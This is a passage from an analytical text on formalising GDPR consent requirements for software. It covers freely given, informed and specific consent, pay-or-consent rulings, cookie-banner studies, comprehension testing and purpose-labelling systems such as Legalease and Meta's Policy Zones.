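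F = ¬C ∧ G ∧ N₁ ∧ (¬P ∨ N₂)

P now determines whether consent is freely given when refusing has a small drawback, such as a longer form to fill in. A customer's consent would still count as freely given in that case, but an employee's would not.

N also has to cover fear. The EDPB treats consent as invalid if the person "feels compelled" to give it, and an employee can feel compelled even if their manager would not have minded a refusal. The imbalance is the main evidence of that fear, which is another reason for a checker to record P.

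The conjunction is also a little too strict about C and G, since bundling only creates a presumption that consent is not free. The difference is small for an engineer because the EDPB allows so few exceptions. A program can treat C like P, with a default result that the controller may try to overturn.

### A photograph for the company website

Suppose a company asks its staff for permission to put their photographs on its website. Nobody's job requires this, and the form can offer a separate choice for each use, so ¬C and G are easy to satisfy. Whether the consent is freely given then depends on N.

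The closest of the EDPB's examples is an office where a film crew will be working. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background, and gives anyone who declines an equivalent desk elsewhere until the filming is over. Unlike the consent form, the desks are evidence of what happens to people who refuse.

The company with the website would need something similar. A record showing that nobody refused would not help much, because employees might have agreed out of fear. A record of people who refused and still got normal pay rises would be better, though it would take years to build up. The software could provide some of the protection, for instance by hiding refusals from line managers. It would also have to avoid showing a team page with eleven faces and one grey outline, which would reveal the refusal to everyone.

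### Tracking walls

A tracking wall is much easier to observe, since an inspector only has to see that the banner blocks the site and offers no way to refuse. One example that Santos, Bielova and Matte give doesn't quite fit this description, because the health site MedicalNewsToday did have a link for refusing. Visitors who clicked it got ten preselected articles instead of the one they had come for. The researchers counted this as a violation too, arguing that refusing should not lead to a restricted service.

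It was less clear whether the law allowed sites to shut out visitors who refuse cookies. Santos, Bielova and Matte compared regulators' positions. The Dutch and Belgian authorities said that sites must stay open to these visitors, while the Spanish authority let sites shut them out unless the site was the only way to exercise a legal right. Recital 25 of the ePrivacy Directive says that access to "specific website content" may depend on accepting a cookie. The researchers think that people who cite this recital to defend cookie walls misread it, and the EDPB's 2020 guidelines supported their view.

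Walls also show why the formula needs C as well as N. A small recipe blog might admit only visitors who accept tracking. The blog has no power over anyone, and a visitor who leaves can find another recipe in seconds, so it is hard to identify any harm. But C is still true, so the consent fails. The availability of other recipes is no defence, because the EDPB does not accept a competitor's service as the alternative. If it did, the validity of a consent would depend on what other companies currently offered, and the controller would have to monitor them.

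### Incentives

The GDPR does not forbid every reward for consenting, and Santos, Breaux and colleagues call incentives a "gray area" in their rubric. A reward for consenting can be the same as a penalty for refusing. For example, one bank might charge €5 a month for an account and take €2 off for customers who let it share their payment details for marketing, while another charges €3 and adds €2 for customers who refuse. At both banks, customers pay €3 if they consent and €5 if they refuse. The EDPB gives an example much like the second bank and considers that consent not freely given, because refusing raises the fee. The first bank could argue that its customers only miss a discount. To tell the two apart, a checker has to know what the account would cost if nobody had asked for consent, which is not recorded in either bank's software.

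The EDPB's other examples suggest a test that is easier to apply, which is whether the benefit needs the data. A fashion retailer asks newsletter subscribers for their shopping preferences so that it can tailor their discounts. Subscribers who withdraw consent go back to general discounts. The EDPB accepts this, and the shop cannot tailor offers to preferences it does not have. The lifestyle app, by contrast, could have kept working without the motion sensor. Engineers can apply the test by cutting off the data and seeing which features can no longer work.

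The test does not explain a third example, in which a fashion magazine lets readers buy make-up before its official launch if they join a mailing list for advertising. The magazine needs a postal address to ship the products, but it does not need to send those readers advertisements all year. The EDPB nevertheless finds no detriment, because the products will "shortly" be on sale to everyone. The consent counts as freely given because the loss is small and temporary, but the guidelines don't define "shortly".

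### Pay or consent

In a "pay or consent" model, people can use a service for free if they agree to behavioural advertising, or pay to use it without such advertising. An early case was the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, which offered readers full access with cookies, limited access without them, or a paid subscription. Santos, Bielova and Matte report that the Austrian data protection authority accepted this in 2018 and described the price as "not unreasonably high".

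The leading judgment is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in July 2023. The dispute with the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, concerned Facebook's practice of combining users' accounts with data about what they did on other sites and apps. The Court held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is an important factor and it must prove the consent was free. This is close to the repaired formula, where P affects the proof but does not determine the answer.

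The Court added that users must be able to refuse unnecessary processing without giving up the service, so they must be offered, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without that processing. The Court did not explain the quoted wording, which appears in its reasoning but not in the formal ruling at the end.

The Court also did not decide whether Facebook's users had consented freely, but left that question to the German court. Santos, Breaux and colleagues cite the judgment as a finding that Meta violated the requirement, which overstates what the Court decided. Anyone who added that reading to the domain knowledge, K, would carry the mistake into every verdict that relied on it.

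Four months after the judgment, Meta began offering its EU users a choice between paying and consenting. The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities asked the EDPB when large platforms may do this. Its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) answers that "in most cases" offering only these two options will not produce valid consent.

The Board's reasoning follows the four parts. An equivalent paid version deals with conditionality, because people can have the service without the advertising. There is still detriment, because people who neither pay nor consent lose the platform, and with it perhaps their contacts, their professional network or the group where parents arrange their children's activities. The loss is worse if the platform was free for years, since users have built up followers and content they cannot take elsewhere. The Board advises platforms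 to consider a third option that is free and has no behavioural advertising. Its ads could depend, for example, on the page being viewed or on topics users pick from a list. Platforms have no duty to offer this option, but the Board says offering it will have a "substantial impact" on whether consent is valid.

The European Commission assessed the same model under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules for "gatekeepers", the largest platforms, and requires consent in the GDPR's sense for certain uses of personal data. Under its recitals, gatekeepers should offer a "less personalised but equivalent alternative" to users who refuse. On 23 April 2025 the Commission found Meta in breach. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), the decision covers March to November 2024, when users could only pay or consent. The fine was €200 million, according to the law firm Taylor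 Wessing's *Meta's pay or OK dilemma*.

Meta replied in *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025) that the Court had already approved a choice between a subscription and a free service with personalised ads. This is partly right, since the EDPB agrees that the judgment does not prohibit such models in principle. But the Court required the alternative to be equivalent and the fee to be appropriate, and it left Meta to prove that consent was free. The DMA also calls for a less personalised version, which was not at issue before the Court.

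By then Meta had changed the model, adding a free option with less personalised ads in November 2024. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected that this option came late in the sequence of screens and that Meta described it in unclear and slanted language (*Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism*, 2026). The Commission did not clear the new version either, saying it was "possible that Meta's non-compliance is ongoing" (quoted in Barczentewicz, *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*).

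In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that Meta would give users an "effective choice" between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. Meta (2026) reports that it rolled out the new screens offering this choice to all users from January 2026, but maintains its "fundamental disagreement" with the Commission.

That was the position in March 2026, when the Commission had yet to gather evidence on how the new screens worked. Meta had also challenged the DMA decision before the EU's General Court and appealed against the dismissal of its earlier lawsuit over the EDPB's opinion (C-454/25 P). Both cases were open in 2025, and a judgment in either could change the position, so anyone relying on this account in late 2026 would need to check for one.

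### Why there is no threshold, and why to set one

A developer building a pay-or-consent screen would want to know the highest appropriate fee. The EDPB gives no figure, and it is hard to see how it could derive one. Each person consents individually, and a fee of €10 a month is trivial for some users and unaffordable for others. A single price could therefore leave only some users with a free choice.

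There is also no agreement on what the fee calculation should include. The EDPB insists that personal data are not a "tradeable commodity", which counts against basing the fee on the revenue from the data. It wants the assessment to start from data protection principles. Meta argues that the Commission is forcing an "unviable business model" on it, and Barczentewicz criticises the Commission for being willing to disregard the economic harm to the companies. The meaning of "necessary" is also uncertain, because the French text of the judgment has "le cas échéant", which is closer to "where applicable".

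People's behaviour does not provide a number either. The campaign group NOYB claims that over 99% of users consent under these models, and calls this "fake consent". The figure is consistent with that description, but also with users not minding the ads much. Measuring how far the rate falls when a platform adds a free option without tracking would be more informative.

"Equivalent" is easier to test, up to a point, because an inspector can list and compare the features of both versions. The EDPB allows differences that result directly from not having the data, so the inspector must also judge whether a missing feature needed the data. Extra features in the paid version are a problem too, because the two are then no longer the same product at different prices. The alternative should also leave out the tracking that feeds the advertising, and much of that tracking happens on the company's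 own servers.

There is still a good case for a threshold. Each platform now assesses its own fee and documents its reasons, and the authorities decide how far to investigate. Developers cannot test a design against that process, and two authorities could judge the same price differently.

A fee threshold can be useful without defining "appropriate". Santos, Bielova and Matte describe a 2017 proposal by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues for two lists of tracking walls: a blacklist of banned situations, and a grey list of situations where the law presumes that consent is not free unless the company proves otherwise. A fee above a set amount could go on the grey list, and a platform with a good reason for charging it could still justify it. A lower fee would not prove that consent was free, so a user who couldn't afford it could still complain. The obvious risk is that every company would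 charge exactly the set amount and claim that it was approved.

The simplest amount to choose is zero. An inspector could then check, usually in a few minutes, whether a large platform offers a free version without behavioural advertising. A platform that doesn't would have to show that consent is freely given anyway. The EDPB imposes no such duty, but the test builds on the factor to which the Board already gives most weight.

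Meta's new screens would be harder to judge. They include a free option, but its ads are still personalised to a limited degree. Whether that counts as behavioural advertising depends on which data Meta continues to use, and an inspector can't see that from the screen.

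## "Informed"

A person can be free to refuse and still not know what they are agreeing to. The law also treats that consent as invalid. "Informed" can mean that the notice contained the required items (disclosure), that an ordinary reader could have understood it (clarity), or that the person consenting did understand it (understanding).

A notice can meet the first two and miss the third. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) reproduces a sample script for asking for consent aloud through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In it, an app called Ride Hailer asks for the user's name, location and mobile number so that it can find them a ride. The wording is simple and includes the app's name, the data and the purpose. But research the paper cites found that users often believe Amazon makes all of Alexa's apps. A user who believes this doesn't know which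 company will get their number, even after hearing a clear and truthful request.

### What software can test

Recital 42 requires the notice to state the controller's identity and the purposes of the processing. The EDPB's guidelines add the types of data and the right to withdraw consent. Where relevant, the notice must also cover decisions that software makes about the person without human involvement, and the risks of sending data to countries without adequate protection. The EDPB's 2026 summary lists only the first four items.

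| Item | What software can test | How a notice can pass and still fail the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The field contains a name | The name belongs to a parent company that customers have never heard of |
| Purposes | Each consent box has a purpose next to it | Few readers know the terms |
| Types of data | The list covers every field in the form | It leaves out what the company infers from the data |
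| Right to withdraw | The text mentions withdrawal | Readers cannot work out how to do it |
| Automated decisions | The text mentions them, if the system makes any | Readers cannot tell what is at stake in the decision |
| Transfer risks | The text mentions them, if data go to such a country | It names the country but not the risk |

Suppose the online shop stores these items in a database, and a program blocks publication of the consent form if the controller or purpose field is empty. This rule would catch a common fault, since Santos, Rossi and colleagues found that 20% of their 407 cookie banners gave no purpose. But it would pass a form whose controller field reads "NLH Processing B.V., acting as controller within the meaning of Article 4(7)", even if every customer knows the shop by another name. Cosmic's disclosure rules have the same limit, although they work on live pages.

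The last two items in the table are harder to check because an empty field may be correct. A shop that makes no automated decisions has nothing to disclose about them, but only someone with access to the code can check whether it makes any.

Software can go slightly further by searching for problem words. European regulators advise companies to avoid qualifiers such as "may" and "some", and Santos, Rossi and colleagues found vague terms in 11% of banners and technical jargon, such as "retargeting cookies", in 9%. A search could flag these phrases, but explaining the jargon makes the banner longer, and the law also requires it to be concise. Each extra item improves disclosure but may reduce understanding. This conflict is worse in speech, since Alexa's users had eight seconds to respond and a list of six items read aloud would be hard to remember.

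### What Orange had to prove

The leading judgment on proof of consent is the CJEU's *Orange România SA v ANSPDCP* (2020). In March 2018 the phone company Orange România signed contracts with customers and attached copies of their identity documents. A clause stated that the customer had been told the copies would be stored and had agreed to this. The Romanian data protection authority fined the company for failing to show valid consent and ordered it to destroy the copies.

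Orange's sales agents had ticked the box for this clause before the customers signed. The company replied that the agents had first explained the purpose and the choice aloud, and had ticked the box only when the customer agreed. That may be true, but the contract could not prove it. The record was complete only in the sense that someone had filled in the field for "informed".

The Court held that the controller must demonstrate that the customer actively consented and had received information beforehand, in clear and plain language, that made the consequences easy to understand. A signature on the whole contract does not prove this without some indication that the customer "actually read and digested" the clause. Santos, Bielova and Matte report that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had gone further and thought the controller must prove that every condition for valid consent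 was met.

Article 7(2) of the GDPR applies when people give consent in a written declaration that also deals with other matters, as Orange's customers did. The request for consent must be clearly distinguishable from those matters, intelligible, easily accessible, and in clear and plain language. As with cookie banners, an inspector can check whether the request stands out, but checking the other requirements takes a user study.

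In the judgment, the Court also listed the period and procedures of the processing among the required items, and these are not among the EDPB's six. The EDPB accepts that consent can be informed even if some details appear only in a separate privacy notice. A developer can avoid the conflict by adding one line to the consent text that states the storage period.

The Court also said that contract terms must not mislead people about whether they can refuse consent and still get the contract. If they do, the consent is neither free nor informed. Orange accepted customers who refused to have their documents copied, but its contracts did not mention this, and those customers had to sign an extra form.

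### The average reader and the actual one

The EDPB wants a message that the "average person" can easily understand, adjusted for audiences such as children. According to the IAPP's *What's new in WP29's final guidelines on transparency*, an earlier draft of the regulators' transparency guidelines also told controllers to check regularly whether the information still suited its actual audience. The final version dropped this instruction. Instead, controllers who are unsure whether people understand the information "can test" it, for instance with user panels.

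The Court's formal ruling requires information that allows the person to understand the consequences easily, which is a standard for the notice. The phrase "read and digested" seems to concern the actual customer's understanding, but the Court used it to explain why a signature proves so little when someone else has ticked the box. The most natural reading is that a controller must show that this customer received the information and that it was clear enough for customers like them, but doesn't have to test each customer's understanding afterwards.

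Software can check whether a person was shown the required information by logging which screens they opened. The EDPB notes that if the controller's identity or the purpose appears only on a second screen, the controller will struggle to prove informed consent unless it can show that the person opened that screen. Checking whether the information is clear requires evidence from readers. The controller doesn't have to prove that each person understood it, which is the third meaning of "informed", but a company that knows its customers misunderstand a notice could hardly claim that the notice is clear.

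### What the banner experiments measured

Most experiments on consent record what people click. In a 2019 study, Christine Utz and colleagues showed different consent banners to website visitors in Germany, with about 2,000 people per version. Among phone users who responded, 74% accepted when the banner had one button to accept and one to decline. When the banner listed each purpose separately with an empty box, 2.7% accepted at least one. When the boxes were already ticked, 86% accepted at least one.

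In *Two Worlds Apart!*, Bielova, Santos and Gray (2023) calculated these percentages without counting people who ignored the banner, who made up more than 60% of phone users shown the two versions with boxes. The gap is still large when they are included, with about 1% of phone users accepting something when the boxes were empty and 34% when they were ticked.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) collected the designs of the five most popular consent tools from 10,000 leading UK websites and tested variants on 40 people in the United States. Moving the reject button off the first screen raised acceptance by 23 percentage points. (*Two Worlds Apart!* reports a fall, evidently by mistake, because it cites the result as evidence that hiding the button increases acceptance.) A later study with 228 British participants found no significant difference.

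The French data protection authority wanted firmer evidence from French users. Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, tested six designs on 3,947 people in France. Highlighting the decline button substantially affected choices, contrary to earlier results. The designs also affected people's later choices on neutral banners, at least in the short term. A site with a fair banner may therefore collect answers that other sites' banners have influenced, and an inspector who looks only at that site would not detect this.

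*Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) studied cookie banners during ordinary browsing. Participants in the United States installed a browser extension that showed them varying banners for a week and carried out their choices where it could. When all the options were equally visible, 61% accepted all cookies. Hiding "reject all" behind extra clicks reduced refusals by 9.4 percentage points, and by 17.8 points on sites that participants visited as part of a survey. Changing the order or colours had little effect.

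These experiments show that layout can change people's answers even when the information stays the same, but they can't show which answer is informed. The French banner that highlighted the decline button also steered people, and a higher refusal rate does not mean more of them understood the question.

Some researchers also asked people what they believed, which is closer to the legal standard. In Utz and colleagues' study, 48% thought that declining on a neutral banner would block or break the website. They were mistaken about the consequences of refusing, and the Court said that contracts must not mislead people about those consequences. In Lin's study, 52.2% thought that closing a banner rejects cookies, although most US websites treat it as acceptance.

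People also struggle with the standard names for purposes. Habib, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Okay, whatever*, gave 1,109 people a shopping task on a prototype website with one of 12 consent designs. Participants most misunderstood "performance" and "functionality", two categories that a leading supplier of consent banners uses. When Elijah Bouma-Sims and colleagues tested banners in the US and the UK in 2023, supplying definitions made no significant difference to comprehension, and few people read them.

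### Why the studies and the legal tests do not meet

Bielova, Santos and Gray compared 17 sets of guidelines from European regulators with 11 user studies. They found 11 gaps and only three points of agreement. Much of the mismatch arises because the guidelines concern whether a banner gives people information and a fair choice, while the experiments mostly count how many people accept. The review reinforces this mismatch by including only studies that measured an effect on people's choices, so a study that tested comprehension alone would not have qualified.

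Regulators want the main text of a consent banner to contain several kinds of information, but experiments that varied the text found no effect on choices. One had only 7 to 15 people per banner, too few to rule out much. Another, with 86 per banner, is more persuasive. Neither result proves that the information was useless to those who read it. In a separate survey, only 7% of participants said they always read the text.

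Words on the buttons seem to work better than words in the paragraph above them. Eryn Ma and Eleanor Birrell tested labels that described the consequences of accepting and declining on about 300 people per version, and found a significant effect on choices. Habib and colleagues found no such effect when they compared "accept only necessary" labels with generic ones, so the exact wording probably matters. Still, a designer with one important fact to convey would do better to put it on the button.

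Regulators also have reasons to be cautious about the research. Staff at the French authority thought that earlier studies weren't specific enough for guidelines, because they tested slightly different designs on people outside France. On neutral banners, for example, 72% of participants accepted in a German study and 60% in an American one. A regulator that based a rule on one of these figures could expect companies to cite the other to challenge it.

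### A comprehension test as a requirement

An engineer can write "informed" as a requirement about readers. For the shop's newsletter box, it might be:

*When 200 of the shop's customers read the consent text at their own pace, at least 170 answer each of these questions correctly.*

1. Which company will send you emails if you tick the box?
2. What will the emails be about?
3. Which of your details will the company use to send them?
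4. What happens to your order if you leave the box empty?
5. How can you stop the emails later?

The figure of 170 comes from a target of 80%. If exactly 80% of all customers could answer a question, a random sample of 200 would include 170 or more correct answers less than 5% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that more than 80% of customers can answer the question.

This test catches faults that the check for empty fields misses. "NLH Processing B.V." fills the field, but customers who have never heard of the company will probably get the first question wrong. The designer can then try the shop's trading name and test again. In the newsletter example at the start, "the customer can understand it" was an assumption in the domain knowledge, K. The test replaces that assumption with evidence, which the shop can keep in case an authority asks for proof. The test doesn't show that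 the text is true, because customers could correctly repeat a false statement about what the shop does with their addresses.

The text of the GDPR does not determine what share of people must understand a consent request. If "average person" meant the median reader, a little over half would be enough. With a threshold of 80%, up to 200,000 people on a mailing list of a million could still misunderstand a given point, though each of them has to give valid consent. Any threshold between these two looks defensible.

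The scoring matters as much as the share. Suppose customers have a 90% chance of getting each question right, and their errors are independent. Then only 59% get all five right (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The notice meets an 80% target for each question but fails badly if the target is 80% of people with a perfect score. Guessing also inflates results. If a share u of people know the answer and the rest choose at random among m options, the share of correct answers is:

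c = u + (1 − u)/m

If 80% of answers to a yes-or-no question (m = 2) are correct, only 60% of people may have known the answer. With four options, about 73% may have known it.

Companies could also choose easy questions. The legal sources limit this a little, since they identify what people need to know, and the Court adds the consequences of consenting. But "What happens to your order?" and "What could the shop learn about you from the links you open?" both concern consequences, and the first is much easier. The company also has to know the right answer, which is difficult if it cannot foresee how it will use the data, as can happen when training AI models.

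The result of a comprehension test also depends on who takes it and what they are told. Paid survey participants may read more carefully than customers in a hurry, and adults' scores are poor evidence of how well teenagers would understand the text in a game made for them. If participants know they have to read the text, the test measures its clarity, which is what the law most plausibly requires. If they simply place an order and answer questions afterwards, the test measures how many people understand the text in normal use. The second score would probably be much lower, so a company that reports only the first should make clear which one it is.

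Repeated testing creates another loophole. The EDPB gives the example of a company that keeps testing a notice until its panels understand it. This is sensible if the company rewrites the notice between tests. If it only draws new samples, a notice just short of the 80% target has about a one-in-three chance of passing at least one of ten tests on any single question. The company should therefore have to report every test.

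A regulator could settle most of this by publishing, for common kinds of consent, the questions to ask readers, the share who must answer correctly and the sampling method. The choices would still be arbitrary, but companies could no longer pick the ones that suited them. The test would work best as a one-sided check. A notice is unclear if half its readers can't tell who will get their data, but a particular customer may still show that a notice misled her even if nearly all readers can tell.

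### The burden on users

An obvious objection to tests is that they would make consent requests even more tiresome. Lin's participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner and visited 54 different websites a week. A 20-second quiz on every site would add 18 minutes a week. People would soon click through the quizzes as carelessly as they click through banners, so their answers would be of little use.

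Testing whether a consent text is clear requires only a sample of readers. The company that wrote the text can pay two hundred people to answer questions about it, instead of asking all of its million customers. The company bears the cost, and it is also the only party that can improve the text. It needs to repeat the test only when the text or the audience changes.

The sample shows that people like this customer can understand the notice, but she may have been distracted or may read the language poorly. This hardly matters for a newsletter, because she can unsubscribe. It matters more when someone agrees to share genetic data with a research company and may be unable to undo the consequences. People rarely face such requests, so asking each of them two questions first would be a small burden. If someone answered wrongly, the program could explain further before asking for consent.

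## "Specific": consent tied to a purpose

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. This principle, called purpose limitation, applies whatever the legal basis for the processing.

A controller that relied on a contract can sometimes reuse the data for a new purpose, if that purpose is compatible with the original one, but a controller that relied on consent normally has to ask again. In one of the EDPB's examples, subscribers consent to a cable TV network using their viewing habits to suggest films. The network later wants to let other companies target advertising at them based on those habits. It needs new consent, because the subscribers agreed only to film suggestions.

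Consent to a purpose covers everything the controller does for that purpose (Recital 32). A shop that has consent to send a newsletter doesn't have to ask separately about storing the address or checking it for typing errors. The scope of consent therefore depends on where one purpose ends and the next begins, which the GDPR does not define.

### One purpose, three or ten

Suppose the online shop wants to use its customers' email addresses and purchase histories in ten ways. It could sort them into three purposes:

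| Purpose | Uses |
|---|---|
| Marketing | Weekly newsletter; birthday discount; reminders about abandoned baskets; adverts on other websites; offers from partner companies |
| Personalisation | Product recommendations; search results sorted by past purchases |
| Analysis | Counting visits to each page; testing page designs; training a sales forecast |

It could also declare all ten as "improving your shopping experience", or declare each one separately. A checker then applies the rule that each box on the consent form may serve only one purpose:

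| Form | Declared as one purpose | Declared as three | Declared as ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Pass | Fail: three purposes in the box | Fail: ten purposes in the box |
| Three boxes | Pass | Pass | Fail: five, two and three purposes |
| Ten boxes | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The shop does the same things with the data in every cell. If its one-box form fails, the shop can make it pass by describing its purposes more vaguely, which is the opposite of what the rule is meant to achieve. Ten uses can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways, so the shop has many groupings to choose from. Customers notice the difference, because one box allows 2 answers, three allow 8 and ten allow 1,024.

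To apply its one-purpose rule, Cosmic uses a language model to sort purposes into categories, rather than relying on the company's own grouping, and then counts the categories behind each box. The result therefore depends on how Li and colleagues defined the categories. They treat receiving emails and sharing data with third parties as separate purposes, which matches the EDPB's view of a retailer that asked for both in a single request. By that standard, the shop's "marketing" group is too broad, since it includes offers from partners. Neither source settles whether a newsletter and a birthday discount are one purpose or two.

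A user study could help here by asking, say, 200 of the shop's customers about each use separately. Suppose 120 accept the newsletter, and of those, 114 also accept the birthday discount but only 18 accept offers from partners. The newsletter and the discount can probably share a box. Adding partner offers to that box would force 102 people to choose between losing the newsletter and accepting offers they don't want. The cut-off for sharing a box would be arbitrary, as it was for comprehension tests, but the shop could no longer change the number of purposes just by renaming them.

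### Labels with an order

The simplest way for software to restrict data to its agreed purposes is to label each item with its purpose and compare that label with the one for the intended use. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because someone who agreed to advertising has also agreed to a newsletter of offers, even though the labels differ.

Pardo and Le Métayer (2024), in *Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent*, use a policy language called PILOT that puts purposes in an order. If a newsletter is a kind of advertisement, then:

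newsletter ≤ advertisement

A program can allow a use *u* if the person consented to some purpose *p* with *u* ≤ *p*. Consent to advertising therefore covers the newsletter, but consent to the newsletter does not cover other advertising.

A PILOT policy also states who may receive the data, until when they may use it, and who they may pass it on to. In one example, a flight search site may use a cookie for special offers until 21 December 2024, and a hotel site may use it for hotel adverts until 19 April. The software compares the company's policy with the user's and transfers data only if the company's is at least as restrictive. Pardo and Le Métayer used a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, to verify this for a cookie banner and a Bluetooth system. The result covers only the exchange of policies and data. PILOT relies on the receiver to enforce the purpose,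 so the result does not show that the flight site will use the cookie only for special offers.

Ordering purposes from broad to narrow also gives companies a reason to ask broadly. A company that gets consent to "commercial purposes" gets consent to every narrower purpose under it. The software can determine which purposes that consent covers, but not whether "commercial purposes" was specific enough to ask for.

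### Following the data through a company

A label on a customer's address achieves little if an employee copies the address into a new table without it. In the satisfaction argument for the newsletter, the domain knowledge, K, included the assumption that "no employee copies the list for some other use". Data-flow tracking moves much of that assumption into the specification, S, because the software passes the label on to every copy.

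Microsoft built a system of this kind for its search engine Bing, as Sen, Guha and colleagues described in *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (2014). It has two parts: Legalease, a language for writing privacy rules, and Grok, a map of where data go (unrelated to the later chatbot). The promise not to use full IP addresses for advertising looks like this in Legalease:

```
DENY DataType IPAddress
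     UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
     ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

An IP address identifies a device's internet connection, and truncating it drops the last part. When a program reads a file of IP addresses, Grok labels the program and whatever it writes, and changes the label if the program truncates the addresses. If a full address reaches an advertising program, the checker reports a violation. Legalease can express consent in the same way. The team's version of Google's privacy policy bans sharing personal information outside the company unless it is marked "OptIn".

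Bing ran about 77,000 data-processing jobs a day. Building the map took 20 minutes, and checking four weeks of data use took another 10. The rules were also easy to write. Twelve Microsoft privacy reviewers, most with little programming experience, read one page of instructions and translated nine policy clauses into rules, mostly correctly, in about 14 minutes.

The labels for types of data were reasonably good. After 12 development teams had each checked about 18 points on the map, the system had high-confidence labels for 60% of it. The labels for purposes were much weaker, because Grok inferred a program's purpose from the role of whoever ran it. If someone on the abuse-detection team ran a query as a favour to the advertising team, Grok would record it as abuse detection. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume programs have the correct purpose labels.

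Bing's checker reported violations after the fact, whereas Meta's system, Policy Zones, can block them. Meta (2024) says it previously relied on access lists and on checks in individual programs, which needed constant audits as the code changed. Meta (2025) gives the example of message data, such as delivery times, which it uses to detect spam and abuse. An engineer labels the source MESSAGING_DATA, and a central file lists the purposes allowed for that label. When someone runs a query, the software works out which tables the query reads and writes, then checks that every source allows the query's declared purpose and that the output has the same label. Where a use depends on consent, it also checks that the users concerned have agreed. Meta reports trillions of these consent checks an hour.

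Labels can spread too far. A table that draws on messaging data only incidentally would get the label, and so would everything built from it. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists this "label creep" among the main difficulties. Meta's remedy is reclassification, which stops the label where the output is no longer sensitive, sometimes after an expert has reviewed it. The company first tried more elaborate rules, but engineers could not work out why the system was blocking them. It now uses unordered labels and handles the subtleties through reclassification, so some of the legal judgment now happens during that step.

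The same checks apply to AI training. Each training job has a "model type", which states its business purpose, such as filtering spam from messages, and the finished model gets the label of the data it was trained on. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) reports that, for data from Meta's AI glasses, a job starts only if every dataset it uses is permitted for its purpose. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) describes how the company has more recently used language models to classify unfamiliar data and to draft fixed rules from the results, which people review. Meta (2026) points out that an error in classification carries through to every later check.

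All these checks compare one label with another. An engineer could declare spam filtering as the purpose but build a model that predicts who is about to buy a car, and the labels would still match. K is smaller than before, but it must still include the assumption that people declare their purposes truthfully.

### Purpose as a plan

A label such as "spam filter" can be checked only if we know what would make it true. Privacy research has mostly treated purposes as opaque labels with little or no meaning of their own, according to *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (2013). *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) is an exception. It defines an action as being for a purpose if someone chooses it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor can't see the plan, but can work out what someone with only that purpose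 would do and compare this with the logged actions.

The auditor scores each action by how much it furthers the purpose. An optimal plan has the highest expected total score and includes no actions that the person could leave out without lowering that score.

A patient has agreed that a clinic may use her record only for treatment. After an X-ray, the clinic can keep the record, send it to a specialist or send it to an advertiser. An immediate diagnosis is worth 10 points and a delayed one 9. If the X-ray is clear, the clinic can make the diagnosis itself. If it is unclear, only the specialist can make the diagnosis, and succeeds two times in three, so sending the specialist the record is worth 6 points on average. The last column shows what the clinic earns.

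| Action | Treatment, clear X-ray | Treatment, unclear X-ray | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the record | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Send it to the specialist | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Send it to the advertiser | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the log shows whether the X-ray was clear and that the record went to the advertiser. If the X-ray was unclear, the clinic was not planning for treatment, because sending the record to the specialist would have scored 6 instead of 0. If the X-ray was clear, sending the record to the advertiser scored the same as keeping it but was redundant, so the log rules out treatment in this case too.

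A log that shows an unclear X-ray and a record sent to the specialist is consistent with the purpose of treatment, but not with profit, because the advertiser pays more. But if the clinic owns the specialist's practice and earns 7 from each referral, sending the record to the specialist is also the most profitable choice, so the same log is consistent with both purposes.

In symbols, let L be the set of behaviours that match the log, and B(p) the set that optimal plans for purpose p could produce. If the clinic may use the record only for treatment, then

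L ∩ B(treatment) = ∅

proves a violation. (The sign ∩ means "what the two sets share", and ∅ is the empty set.) If the sets do overlap, the clinic may have complied, or it may have had another purpose that leads to the same behaviour. This is a one-sided check. A ban works the other way round. If the rule is "not for profit" and L shares nothing with B(profit), the clinic has complied. Consent usually works like the first rule, because it permits the purposes it names and no others.

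One can object that a purpose is an intention, and logs don't record intentions. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) largely accept this in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*. They consider it practically impossible to prove compliance, and say that a doctor whose referrals fit treatment has "tenable deniability" if accused of making them for profit. But they argue that a log can still rule out a purpose, and that someone who passes the audit is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That is most of what matters to the patient, since her record went only where her treatment required.

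Several logs together can also reveal more than a single log can. A clinic that owned the practice and cared only about profit would refer patients with clear X-rays too, and each of those referrals rules out treatment as the purpose. The clinic could avoid detection only by giving up the income from them. In an example from Tschantz and colleagues, a diagnosis scores 12 for treatment and each referral scores 9 for profit. With those scores, a doctor interested only in profit would refer the clear cases as well, so they are wrong to write that referring only the unclear cases is optimal for both purposes.

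The method depends heavily on the scores, which come from domain knowledge. A clinic that sent a clear X-ray to the specialist could reply that a second opinion is worth more than its score in the table. The audit would also flag some honest people who planned poorly.

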